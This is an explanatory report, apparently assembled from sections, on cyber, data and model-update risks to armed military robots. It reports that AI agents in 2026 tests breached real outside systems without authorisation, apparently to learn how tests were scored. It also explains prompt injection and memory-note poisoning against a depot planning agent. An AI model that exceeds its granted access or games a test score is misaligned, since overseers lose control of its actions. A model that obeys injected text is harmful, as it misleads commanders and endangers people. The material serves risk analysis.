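A mechanic's laptop can carry harmful software to a robot that has no internet connection. For example, the mechanic might download an update to the laptop and later plug the laptop into robot 4. An intruder who had compromised the laptop could then copy the robot's stored video and maps, erase software the robot needs to start, or lower the score at which the robot treats a figure as a target. If the mechanic services the fail-safe unit with the same laptop, the intruder can reach that unit too and may be able to change its rules as well as its settings.

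*Towards data-driven autonomous cyber defence for military unmanned vehicles*, a paper in the University of Oslo's archive, explores how an attacker with internal access to a real military ground vehicle could disrupt its functions, and how the resulting data could help engineers design a detector. The study assumes this access from the start, so it covers the damage an intruder could do but not how hard it is to get in. The researchers wanted vehicles to be able to detect and manage attacks without a person, which would matter most when a jammer has cut the link to the control room.

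Updates also repair the faults that intruders use, so delaying them is risky. Officials from one weapon programme told GAO that they were supposed to install security fixes within 21 days of release, but that testing a fix fully could take months. They had good reason to test, because a bad update to a missile could be catastrophic. Some deployed weapons could receive updates only when they returned to particular places, so crews might operate them for long periods with known vulnerabilities.

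The Army wants to get software updates to deployed weapons faster. Its budget text for fiscal year 2026, copied on HigherGov, includes better electronic and automated delivery of these updates. With such delivery, no one at the depot would have to make the trip with the laptop, and all six robots would get repairs sooner. It would also let an intruder who controlled the update server reach all six at once, including their fail-safe units if those accept updates from the same server.

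### Suppliers

The companies that make a robot's computer, radio and software buy parts and code from other companies. An intruder at any of these companies could read design documents, learn which faults are still unrepaired, disrupt a delivery of spare parts, or alter a product before the army receives it. The intruder could also corrupt a model's training data, which is called data poisoning. The army's signature checks won't catch an altered program if the supplier has unknowingly signed it.

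A fail-safe unit can share a weakness with the main computer even when no wire connects them. If both use the same chip or the same open-source software, tampering with that component affects both.

Attackers can use a small supplier's access to reach far into a company's network. GAO recounts that in 2013 attackers first entered the network of the American retailer Target through a heating and refrigeration subcontractor. The payment system had no direct internet connection, but the attackers reached it through an unrelated system on the same network. They obtained data on 41 million customers.

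Military testers can't always test for attacks through suppliers. GAO reports that in at least one case they couldn't fully assess a weapon because it used its contractor's corporate networks, which they weren't allowed to attack. None of the tests GAO reviewed covered counterfeit parts. The Pentagon's cyber crime centre, DC3, has developed a platform that quickly and automatically shares threat information with defence companies, so that one company's discovery can protect the others.

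### What auditors and testers have found

The most detailed public evidence about weapons is fairly old. For its 2018 review, GAO read cybersecurity reports on selected weapons tested between 2012 and 2017 and interviewed officials, including staff from nine programme offices. It found that nearly all major programmes that had operational tests in those years had vulnerabilities that could endanger their missions.

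The testers mostly used simple tools. One team of two people needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to gain full control of it. Another guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Some failures came from neglect. One programme had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and testers used the same weaknesses to take control again.

Operators often didn't notice the test teams. One team worked undetected for several weeks. Another restarted a system during a test, and the operators didn't suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal for that system. In a third case, the intrusion detector correctly flagged the testers, but its warning was always red, so people had stopped paying attention to it. Something similar could easily happen at the depot with 173 false alarms a day.

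Programme officials objected that the tests were unrealistic because testers received design information that an enemy wouldn't have. Test organisations replied that enemies don't face the testers' limits on time and money. Most assessments lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system, whereas a determined enemy could spend months or years. The tests probably underestimate what a patient state could do, although the testers may have known more than an ordinary intruder would.

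The nine offices in the review were also not a representative sample, and programmes could still repair faults before their weapons entered service. One of the systems kept out remote attackers, though not people with physical access. GAO withheld the names of the weapons, so outsiders cannot tell whether any was a ground robot.

GAO's latest follow-up, *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), reports that fewer major programmes than in the previous year carried out key cybersecurity assessments before the events those assessments should inform. Among programmes on a faster route, meant to produce a prototype or field a weapon within five years, four of 19 (21%) had completed or planned the recommended assessments before moving to another route, compared with three of 12 (25%) the year before. Some of the others planned their tests for later. These figures measure how much testing programmes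 do, not how many tests they fail, so they do not prove that weapons are easier to break into than in 2018. They do mean that fewer programmes will learn about their weaknesses while repairs are still cheap.

GAO also found that most programmes lacked a strategy for "zero trust", an approach in which a system verifies every request for access, including requests from inside its own network. Zero trust would at least partly address the problem of the trusted console. One reason the programmes gave for not having a strategy was a lack of network connectivity, but that offers limited protection because testers and attackers have found ways around air gaps.

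The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees tests of weapons under realistic conditions. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls for significant, sustained investment in test facilities, including those that imitate new threats. DOT&E also reports that it had too little data to judge whether the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, which US Cyber Command uses for its own operations, could carry out its mission under cyber-attack. If the command that specialises in cyber operations can't yet produce that evidence, a small robot programme may struggle to do so.

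The office has also lost staff since the Defense Secretary ordered it to cut its workforce in May 2025. GAO concluded that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight" (quoted in Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026). Some of the office's staff told GAO (2026) they worried that the armed services could use the faster route to avoid certain tests.

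In its report for fiscal year 2023, DOT&E found that military commands "almost always" improved after an assessment, because each one came with recommendations. A year earlier, DOT&E had observed that even partial use of zero trust could help commands with experienced cyber defenders keep fighting through an attack. Both findings concern large organisations with expert staff, whereas the six depot robots have a commander and perhaps a mechanic, neither of whom is likely to be a cyber specialist.

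McKeown, a Pentagon official, told a conference that his department publishes its analyses of weapons, but he doubted that the combatant commands understood what the findings meant for their missions (Breaking Defense, 2025).

### Disabling a robot, stealing its data and firing its gun

An attacker who wants to disable a robot only has to jam its link or crash its software. To steal data, they need to read files or listen to traffic they can decode. Directing the weapon is much harder, because the attacker would need to send an order that passes every check or change the software at the depot. Either method would work only while an operator has the weapon armed and the fail-safe unit isn't blocking it. An attack that achieves one of these effects doesn't prove that the others are possible.

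The public tests provide fairly good evidence that attackers can disable systems and steal data. GAO describes systems that partly shut down after a simple scan, and a test team that downloaded 100 gigabytes of data. The Oslo researchers worked on disrupting a real military vehicle.

There is less evidence about whether attackers could direct a weapon. Some testers in GAO's review took full control of weapon systems, and one team could see operators' screens and manipulate the system, but GAO does not report that anyone fired a weapon. In a comparable civilian case in 2015, researchers entered a Jeep Cherokee's systems through an internet-connected component and could then remotely shut off the engine and control the brakes.

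There seems to be no public account of an enemy breaking into an armed ground robot and firing its gun. This is only somewhat reassuring, because armies have reason to keep such an event secret, and until recently there were very few of these robots to attack.

### Whether AI changes the balance

An AI system that can find software faults is useful to both intruders and defenders. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how well advanced models can carry out cyber-attacks. But success on a simulated network can't be used to estimate the chance of breaking into a robot, because the simulation has only the defences its builders give it and may not include a military radio link or anything like the depot's signing keys.

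AI probably matters most in the time between the release of a security fix and its installation. A public fix can show attackers where the fault is. Suppose the depot robots receive a fix 90 days after its release, and an enemy needs 60 days to develop a working attack from it. The robots are exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the enemy's work to five days, the exposure grows to 85 days, and the army would have to deliver the fix within 35 days of its release to bring the exposure back to 30.

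Defenders can use the same AI systems to search their own code, and they have the advantage of seeing all of it. If they repair a fault before anyone else knows about it, the enemy may never exploit it. But engineers still have to check that the repair doesn't break anything else and then install it on every robot, which took months in GAO's account. For armed robots, AI therefore seems likely to favour attackers as long as armies find faults faster than they can safely install repairs.

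## How outside data change a robot's behaviour without a break-in

The depot's firewall and signature checks can't show whether a message is true. The robots rely on data from satellites, allied units, mapmakers and members of the public, and bad data from any of them can change what the robots do while every computer on the network works normally.

External data can be false, meaning wrong from the start, or stale, meaning that they were right once. A receiver can also misread accurate data. A signature helps against some false data and a time stamp helps against stale data, but neither prevents misreading. At the depot, the main sources might go wrong like this:

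| Data | What the robots use them for | False | Stale | Misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positions | Working out where they are | An enemy imitates the signals | The robot loses the signal and keeps using its last position | Two programs use different map grids |
| Identification signals | Recognising friendly forces | An enemy copies an unencrypted code | An old reply stays on the display | Software takes silence as proof of an enemy |
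| Maps | Planning routes and staying inside the boundary | A surveyor enters the wrong corner point | Engineers have since moved the fence | The robot treats a ditch as a road |
| Target and protected-site lists | Permitting or forbidding fire | A clerk lists the wrong building | A clinic has opened since the last edition | Software matches a name to the wrong address |
| Other units' tracks | Knowing about things they can't see | Another robot mislabels a farmer | The vehicle has driven on | The robot counts one vehicle as two |
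| Commercial imagery | Updating maps and lists | A decoy looks like a launcher | The picture predates a new wall | An analyst takes a school for a barracks |
| Text | Learning of sightings and plans | Somebody invents a sighting | A forwarded message describes last week | Software takes a quotation for an order |

Some of these data become outdated much faster than others. A track is a running record of an object's position, speed and identity. If a truck moves at 10 metres a second, a track that is 30 seconds old shows it 300 metres from its current position. An entry in a list of buildings may stay correct for ten years and then become wrong in an afternoon.

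### False positions

A satellite receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from at least four satellites. It multiplies the travel times by the speed of light to get distances, corrects for the error in its own clock, and calculates the position that matches those distances. A spoofer sends imitation signals with slightly different timing. Light travels 60 metres in 0.2 microseconds, so a very small change in timing can move robot 4's calculated position onto the public road.

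*UT Austin Researchers Successfully Spoof an $80 Million Yacht at Sea* (University of Texas at Austin, 2013) describes how a team used false signals to turn a yacht off its course in the Mediterranean, with the owner's consent. The ship's equipment raised no alarm. The team forged open civilian signals. Encrypted military signals are much harder to forge, though an enemy can still jam them or rebroadcast genuine ones with a delay.

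A robot can check its satellite position against its own record of how far it has driven. With the 1% error assumed earlier for the depot robots, robot 4's motion estimate is accurate to about 4 metres after 400 metres of driving, so a sudden jump of 60 metres stands out. After six kilometres, the expected error is 60 metres, and the same jump could be mistaken for ordinary drift.

A slow shift in the false satellite position is harder to catch. Suppose the software corrects its motion estimate to match the satellite position once a minute. If the false position moves by one metre between corrections, no single comparison looks suspicious, but the error reaches 60 metres after an hour. A fail-safe unit that gets its position from the same receiver will have the same error and detect no violation of the area limit.

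### The school on the target list

On 28 February 2026, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Press accounts of the Pentagon's investigation describe in detail how an outdated entry can stay on a target list. People approved the strike, so it was not an autonomous attack.

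Commercial satellite images showed walls between the school and the compound by 2017, and a painted football pitch and play markings in 2018. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database for developing targets. The same military therefore had correct information for about seven years, but it did not reach the list.

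Accounts differ on whether anyone received a warning. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, reports that some staff at US Central Command expected the Maven Smart System to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. The company Palantir developed Maven, which combines more than 150 data inputs to help staff with targeting. Palantir said it "is not responsible for the underlying data". Zee News found no evidence that the software had malfunctioned or chosen the school by itself.

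CNN's sources, in contrast, said the targeting databases flagged some Iranian records as outdated. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* relays their claim that senior commanders approved strikes anyway for the sake of speed. Both accounts could be right, since a flag in a database doesn't help a person who expects some other program to warn them. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one about every 86 seconds, which left little time for anyone to check.

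Much of the data behind the opening strikes was over ten years old, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). Analysts had updated the records of mobile and higher-threat sites first. This order makes sense for finding missile launchers, which move, but the use of a fixed building can also change, for example when it becomes a school.

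All of this comes from unnamed officials, and by July the Pentagon had not published its findings. The basic claim about stale data has been consistent since March, when two sources told Reuters that officials appeared to have used outdated intelligence (The Straits Times, *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*). The outlets may have spoken to some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

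An armed robot using the same list would have had the same error in its data. A rule never to fire at a protected site would not have stopped it from firing at the school, because the list did not identify the school as one.

### Objects that fool a camera

A robot's camera records whatever an enemy puts in front of it. The simplest way to exploit this is with a decoy, such as an inflatable tank. A less familiar method is to alter an object's markings so that a trained model mislabels it, even though a person can often still recognise it.

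An image model computes the score for each possible label from many thousands of pixels. A slight change to one pixel barely moves a score, but thousands of slight changes that move it in the same direction can together change the label the model chooses.

*The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (Eckersley, 2018) describes a model turtle whose markings made vision software label it a rifle. Athalye and colleagues, who built the turtle, reported in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018) that the markings fooled the software in 82 of 100 photographs taken from different viewpoints. An attacker can find such markings more easily with access to the software's internal workings, but Eckersley notes that attacks also work fairly efficiently without it.

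More recently, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran physical tests of published attacks on the sign-reading systems of commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. Some attacks succeeded 100% of the time against particular functions, but they did not carry over well to other systems. The overall success rate was much lower than the team had expected from earlier research.

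One likely reason is that many commercial systems remember a sign once they have detected it, so an attacker has to hide the sign in every picture. Suppose a car takes 20 pictures as it approaches a stop sign, and an attacker's stickers hide the sign from the model in 90% of pictures. If the errors are independent, the chance that the car misses the sign in all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

The same memory makes it easier to make a robot detect something that isn't there. If a marking produces a false sign in 10% of pictures, the chance of at least one false detection in 20 pictures is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Successive pictures look alike, so real errors would not be independent and both results would be less extreme. But a designer who gives the depot robots a long memory so that they don't lose track of intruders should expect them to keep tracking false intruders for longer too.

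None of these tests involved an armed robot. A thermal camera detects heat, so paint that fools an ordinary camera may have no effect on it. No one seems to have published how often altered objects fool a weapon in service.

Eckersley wanted militaries to avoid machine learning where an adversary can supply the input, until researchers understand these attacks better. Taken literally, this would rule out a trained model on any armed robot with a camera, since the enemy can always walk in front of the camera. A less strict version would let the model point out possible targets but never authorise a shot by itself.

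Models also fail when nobody is trying to fool them, as with the friendly unit whose uniforms were new to the depot robots. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) points out that uniforms may change during a long war. Eckersley adds that such models usually estimate their own certainty poorly.

### Counting one report twice

Waiting for a second report protects against a bad one only if the two come from separate observations, and on a network it is easy to lose track of whether they do.

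Suppose 5% of the vehicles that approach the depot are hostile. Robot 4 reports that a truck is hostile, and such a report is ten times as likely for a hostile vehicle as for a harmless one. The calculation is easiest with odds. A 5% chance means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The report multiplies the odds by ten, which gives 10 to 19, so the probability that the truck is hostile is

10 / (10 + 19) ≈ 34%

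Now a report of equal strength arrives from the command network. If it comes from a separate observation whose errors are independent of robot 4's, the odds grow tenfold again, to 100 to 19:

100 / (100 + 19) ≈ 84%

But if the network has only passed on robot 4's own report, the message adds no new information and the correct probability is still 34%. A robot with a rule to fire above 80% would shoot in one case and hold its fire in the other, although the two messages might look identical.

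Even a small chance of copying makes a difference. Say that a sensor labels 80% of hostile vehicles and 8% of harmless ones as hostile, which gives the factor of ten. Let *c* be the chance that the later report merely repeats the earlier one. Then

P(both reports | hostile) = 0.8 × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.8]

P(both reports | harmless) = 0.08 × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.08]

When *c* is 10%, the two reports together multiply the odds by about 48 instead of 100, and the probability falls from 84% to about 72%. When *c* is 50%, the probability falls to 47%. The drop is steep because two independent false alarms about the same harmless truck are rare (8% of 8% is 0.64%), while a copied report always repeats the original's false alarm.

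Loops make the problem worse. If all six robots repeat robot 4's report and the software counts each message as new evidence, one look by one camera produces odds of a million to 19, a probability of more than 99.99%.

Engineers can reduce this error by giving each observation a label that stays with it across the network, so that every receiver counts it only once. Where the label is missing, the software can use only the strongest report. This is cautious, but with two independent sightings of a real attacker, the robot would still put the probability at 34% and might wait too long.

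Labels don't help when different sensors share a weakness, as the two Patriot batteries may have in 2003. All six depot robots would share a weakness if they ran the same trained model.

### The USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F Super Hornet that was about to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew then fired at another Super Hornet and narrowly missed. Both people in the first jet ejected and survived. The carrier's aircraft had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen hours earlier, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected.

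Ships and jets in a carrier group share data through a radio network called Link 16. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, by a retired captain of three similar cruisers, explains that each jet uses the network to send its identity and location. The cruiser also automatically sends an encrypted friend-or-foe (IFF) challenge before firing a missile, and its missile system won't fire at an aircraft if it receives a valid answer from it. During an attack like the one that night, the crew's task is to shoot down anything they haven't positively identified as friendly.

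Neither Link 16 nor the IFF equipment was working well. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation report on "numerous losses of Link 16" in the days and hours before the shots. The IFF equipment sometimes displayed stale returns or failed to match its returns with other data. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the early-warning plane overhead had radar trouble.

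The longest Link 16 outage that evening lasted from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m., according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The crew fired at 11:25 p.m., so this outage alone can't explain the mistake. By then the people on watch believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and their system had tagged the two jets as "unknown". The crew then identified the jets as anti-ship cruise missiles.

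The watch had recently changed. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. This matters a great deal to what silence means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine in ten unidentified objects near the carrier are friendly jets and the rest are missiles. Friendly jets answer 95% of challenges and missiles never do. If the IFF equipment works, an object that doesn't answer is a missile with probability

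0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 69%

If the equipment misses half of the answers, a friendly jet appears silent 52.5% of the time, and the probability falls to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.525) ≈ 17%

The display would look the same in both cases. An operator who knows about the fault should doubt that the object is a missile, while one who doesn't has fairly good reason to think it is.

The investigators did not accept bad data as an excuse. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), they found that people on watch across the carrier group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". They called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also thought the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the shot at the other jet.

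Some of the correct information was on a screen at the time. At 11:25 the carrier group's military lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the symbols for friendly forces, on what others had identified as an enemy missile. Somebody then radioed, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain, who was overseeing the fight for the group, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

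Accounts of the cause emphasise different factors. The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little training together, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group, but does not mention the data links. The investigation also cites the condition of the IFF equipment and the Link 16 position messages. TWZ adds that the Navy later found the IFF problem on other ships and had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the ships' combat system.

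The fuller account is more convincing because crews on other ships could have met the same IFF fault, however well they had trained together. Training still mattered, as the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and better training might have led the operators to question the display.

An autonomous weapon in the cruiser's place would have received the same "unknown" tracks. It would probably have lacked some of the information that people in the group had, such as that jets were coming in to land, unless its designers had supplied that as data. But it would have obeyed a recall at once if anyone had sent one during those five minutes.

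Other crews have also mistaken aircraft for threats because identification was missing or misread. In February 2024 a German frigate in the Red Sea fired two missiles at a US drone that its crew could not identify, and both missed only because of a technical error, according to The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Shoots Down F/A-18 Fighter in Friendly Fire Incident*. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes labelled an Iranian airliner an F-14 fighter and shot it down with 290 people on board. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* recounts that specialists on a nearby frigate correctly read the airliner's civilian transponder code at almost the moment the Vincennes fired.

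### Software that reads text

So far, each kind of data has had a fixed place in the robot's software. A position goes into the navigation program, which can't treat it as an order. The separation between data and orders largely disappears when a language model reads the data.

A language model is trained to take in text and produce more text, one short piece at a time. An agent is a program that connects a language model to tools such as a search engine, a database or a route planner. The depot commander might ask an agent to read the night's reports and suggest where to send the robots.

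The agent's program first combines the developer's rules, the commander's request and a list of the available tools into a single text and gives it to the model. The model responds with a request to use a tool, for example to fetch the latest reports from civilians. The program runs the tool, adds the reports to the text and gives the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model produces an answer or takes an action, such as sending a patrol plan to the robots.

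The model receives the commander's request and a stranger's report as parts of the same sequence. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give the commander's words priority. But this priority is a tendency learned from examples, and it may fail when the wording differs from those examples.

Prompt injection is text in outside material that a language model wrongly treats as an instruction. A civilian report might contain a sentence asking the software to leave the north gate out of the patrol plan. If the model follows this instruction, the robots receive a properly signed plan from an authorised system and leave the gate unguarded, without the sender having to log in or steal a key.

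Outside data can also change a robot's behaviour by accident. Suppose a soldier forwards last week's order to fire on vehicles at the north gate and asks whether it is still in force. A person would recognise the question, but a model might act on the quoted order.

Databases once had a similar problem, which engineers largely solved by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent barrier, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection.

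Filters and better training can make these attacks succeed less often, but an enemy who can submit reports to a public chatbot can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The effect of a successful attack depends on the agent's tools. It can mislead the commander if the agent can only write a summary, or move the robots if the agent can send orders.

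### Military trials of agents

The United States has the most visible programme. Its January 2026 military AI strategy created Agent Network, a project to experiment with AI agents in battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. In 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, had hired the company Scale AI to build planning agents under a programme called Thunderforge, at first for the US commands responsible for the Pacific and Europe.

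In January 2026, the same office opened a $100 million competition for drone-control software that turns a commander's plain-language orders into instructions for groups of uncrewed vehicles. Competitions of this kind produce prototypes, so this one is not evidence that a language-model agent has controlled an armed drone in combat.

The evidence about China is more indirect. In *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms*, Reuters (2025) examined research papers, patents and procurement records and found that Chinese military institutions and suppliers were interested in using models from the company DeepSeek, including for drones. These records are better evidence of intentions than of tests, and they predate 2026. There is even less public evidence of agents in command or drone trials in other countries.

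Plain-language control would suit a tired commander better than a complicated menu, but it brings back an old source of error, the ambiguous order. "Cover the north gate" could mean that robot 4 should watch the gate or that it should be ready to shoot at anyone who comes through. The stored plans on the depot console avoid this by making the commander choose explicitly between "watch" and "hold".

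### Civilian agents that exceeded their authority

In 2026, two AI developers disclosed that agents had reached real outside systems without authorisation during tests. One of them, OpenAI, reported in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that its own agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

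On 30 July, Anthropic similarly disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

According to these accounts, no outsider had to trick the agents. The incidents differ from prompt injection and are in one respect more troubling, because filtering hostile text would not have prevented them. They also show that an agent can do real damage while pursuing something as trivial as a test score. A military that connects an agent to its command network would therefore have to consider everything the agent's access lets it do, as well as its assigned task.

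The agents were working on cybersecurity tests, with tools and skills suited to breaking into computers. The image model in a depot robot produces labels and scores, and cannot write a program or contact another system. The agents' behaviour therefore does not imply that armed robots are likely to start choosing their own targets.

A failure rate can't be calculated from the incidents because two developers reported the cases they found, but the number of comparable tests that ended without incident is not public. Even an exact rate would apply only to the models and tasks tested, and a model that plans patrols might fail more or less often.

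The closest military equivalent would be a planning agent with an account on the depot's command network. If it could issue signed orders, it could send all six robots to the wrong side of the depot without changing their software. It could also make them fire, but only if its account allowed it to change the weapon setting from "hold".

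## How a weapon's software keeps changing after deployment

The depot's maintenance team chose to lower the robots' threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 and could have tested the new value first. People would have less control over some other changes. Engineers may retrain a model on field footage that nobody has fully checked, a robot may adjust its own parameters on patrol, or a supplier may deliver a replacement model that the army can test but can't really understand.

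### Frozen models, updates, onboard learning and stored memory

A frozen model's parameters don't change while it is in use. One military example is Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's language model Claude that the Pentagon has used since March 2025. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that its deployed models are static and can't change on their own. A frozen model's results can still get worse if the things it has to recognise change.

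To retrain a model at a base, engineers collect data from the field, adjust the model's parameters on their own computers, test the new version and install it as an update. The model then stays fixed until the next update. The US Navy does this for undersea vehicles that look for mines.

Onboard learning can change a model in the field without anyone checking the result first. No public account seems to show a fielded weapon that does this, though a state could keep one secret. The closest example is a prototype that US Navy engineers Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues describe in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (2023). They tested it on small pictures of digits, but eventually want to track activity on the decks of aircraft carriers.

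A model's behaviour can also change while its parameters stay fixed, if its stored memory or context changes. Suppose the depot's planning agent keeps a file of notes and reads it every night. If someone adds "alarms at the north gate are usually deer", the agent may send fewer patrols there. Every language model in military use receives new context with each request, but it is less clear whether any military agent keeps notes between sessions.

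Older weapons have stored settings that work similarly. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes how crews prepare Aegis, a combat system on warships. Before each deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors reviews the mission and prepares packages of automatic and semi-automatic behaviour, which the captain can activate. The ship may respond differently to the same aircraft under different packages, but people have chosen those differences in advance.

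### The case for adapting

Freezing the model permanently would avoid most of the problems in this section, but an enemy can study a frozen model's mistakes and keep exploiting them. Feldman and colleagues describe two opposing forces that keep adapting to each other, and argue that large models, which take days to train, can't keep up.

The surroundings also change. According to Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a call for research proposals, existing software was built for uniform seabeds with little marine life and has trouble telling targets from animals in cluttered coastal waters. Latent AI, a company that works on the Navy's retraining project, quotes Alex Campbell, the Navy service lead at the Defense Innovation Unit, as saying that the seabed in the Red Sea looks different from the one off Hawaii. He also mentioned "constantly changing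 adversary tactics".

The digit experiment gives an idea of how far a frozen model's accuracy can fall. Goodman and colleagues trained a small model on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees. It classified digits rotated by 10 to 20 degrees with 100% accuracy, but at 90 to 120 degrees its accuracy fell to 22%, while random guessing would give about 10%. Disguised tanks differ from rotated digits, but any model can lose accuracy in this way when it receives images very unlike its training images.

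How often a model needs updating depends on how fast the enemy adapts. Suppose the depot robots' model is 95% accurate just after an update and loses two percentage points a week as intruders find new ways to hide. Its average accuracy is about 69% with an update every six months and about 94% with an update every six days.

Frequent updates give more chances for mistakes. If each update has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault, an army that installs 61 a year has a 46% chance of at least one bad update, compared with 2% for an army that installs two. But if the next update always removes the fault, the robots spend about 1% of their time running a faulty version at either rate. Fast updating is therefore worse mainly when engineers skip checks to save time, or when a fault carries over from one version to the next.

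### Retraining in practice

Doug Beck, then director of the Defense Innovation Unit, said that operators of the Navy's Lionfish undersea vehicle used to have to take the software out, mail it to engineers and wait six months to get it back (Taylor, 2024, *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles*).

Project AMMO, which Beck's office runs with the Navy, was meant to fix this. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai — AMMO* lists the steps. Engineers monitor the deployed model, get its data off the vehicle, retrain it, convert it to run on the vehicle's hardware, validate it and send it back. One tool, described in the unit's *Fiddler Labs — AMMO*, detects when incoming data start to differ from earlier data, a sign that the model may need retraining.

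The Navy tested faster retraining of target-recognition software for underwater drones at an exercise in autumn 2023. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that update time fell 97%, from six months to a few days. All five companies in the project then moved from prototypes to production, according to ExecutiveBiz. Domino Data Lab, one of the five, claims a slightly larger cut. Its *What the Navy AI and data strategy asks of defense programs* puts the old retraining cycle at 12 months and the new one at six days. In April 2025 the company won $16.5 million to continue the work, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push*.

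All of these results measure speed, and they come from the office that ran the project and the companies it paid. The public accounts don't give the models' accuracy before and after retraining. An error would also have different consequences from an error at the depot. These vehicles look for mines, so a bad update is more likely to leave a mine undetected than to make a machine shoot somebody.

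Ukraine has far more combat data. In December 2024, Reuters reported that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had gathered two million hours of battlefield footage since 2022. Its founder said the footage could teach AI systems combat tactics and how to spot targets. In January 2026, Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster, opened a "Dataroom", built with Palantir, where developers can train and test models on battlefield data. The early work was on detecting and intercepting enemy drones. In both cases, training happens on computers away from the front, and developers must then install the trained model in a weapon. Neither case is evidence that a Ukrainian drone changes its own parameters in flight.

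Software on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for tests, changed very quickly under close supervision. In April 2024 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced that AI software had flown the aircraft in close-range dogfights against a crewed F-16. The teams had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights in less than a year. Safety pilots were on board and could take over. This pace may be hard to match outside a test programme, because an army with hundreds of robots at the front couldn't put an engineer and a safety pilot in each one.

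### One step of learning

Whether learning happens at a base or on the robot, the basic step is usually this:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient of the error

The parameters are the model's adjustable numbers. The error measures how far the model's output is from the answer the trainers supplied. The gradient has one number for each parameter, giving how steeply the error would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The minus sign moves each parameter in the opposite direction, so the error falls. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

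This calculation uses an invented model with a single parameter, *w*. The model multiplies *w* by the contrast between a figure and its background in a thermal image to get a score for "person". On a warm summer night the contrast is 0.5, so if *w* is 1.2, the score is 0.6. The figure is a person, so the correct score is 1. The error, defined here as the square of the difference, is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16.

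The gradient is 2 × (0.6 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1,

new *w* = 1.2 − 0.1 × (−0.4) = 1.24

The score for the same image rises to 0.62, which is slightly better. A learning rate of 5 would move *w* to 3.2 and the score to 1.6, further from the right answer than before. (Real models usually keep scores between 0 and 1, but they can overshoot in the same way.)

If somebody labels the person as "not a person", the supplied answer is 0. The gradient becomes +0.6, *w* falls to 1.14 and the score falls to 0.57. The equation moves the score towards the supplied answer whether or not that answer is correct, so a wrong label makes the model worse.

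### Where correct labels come from in combat

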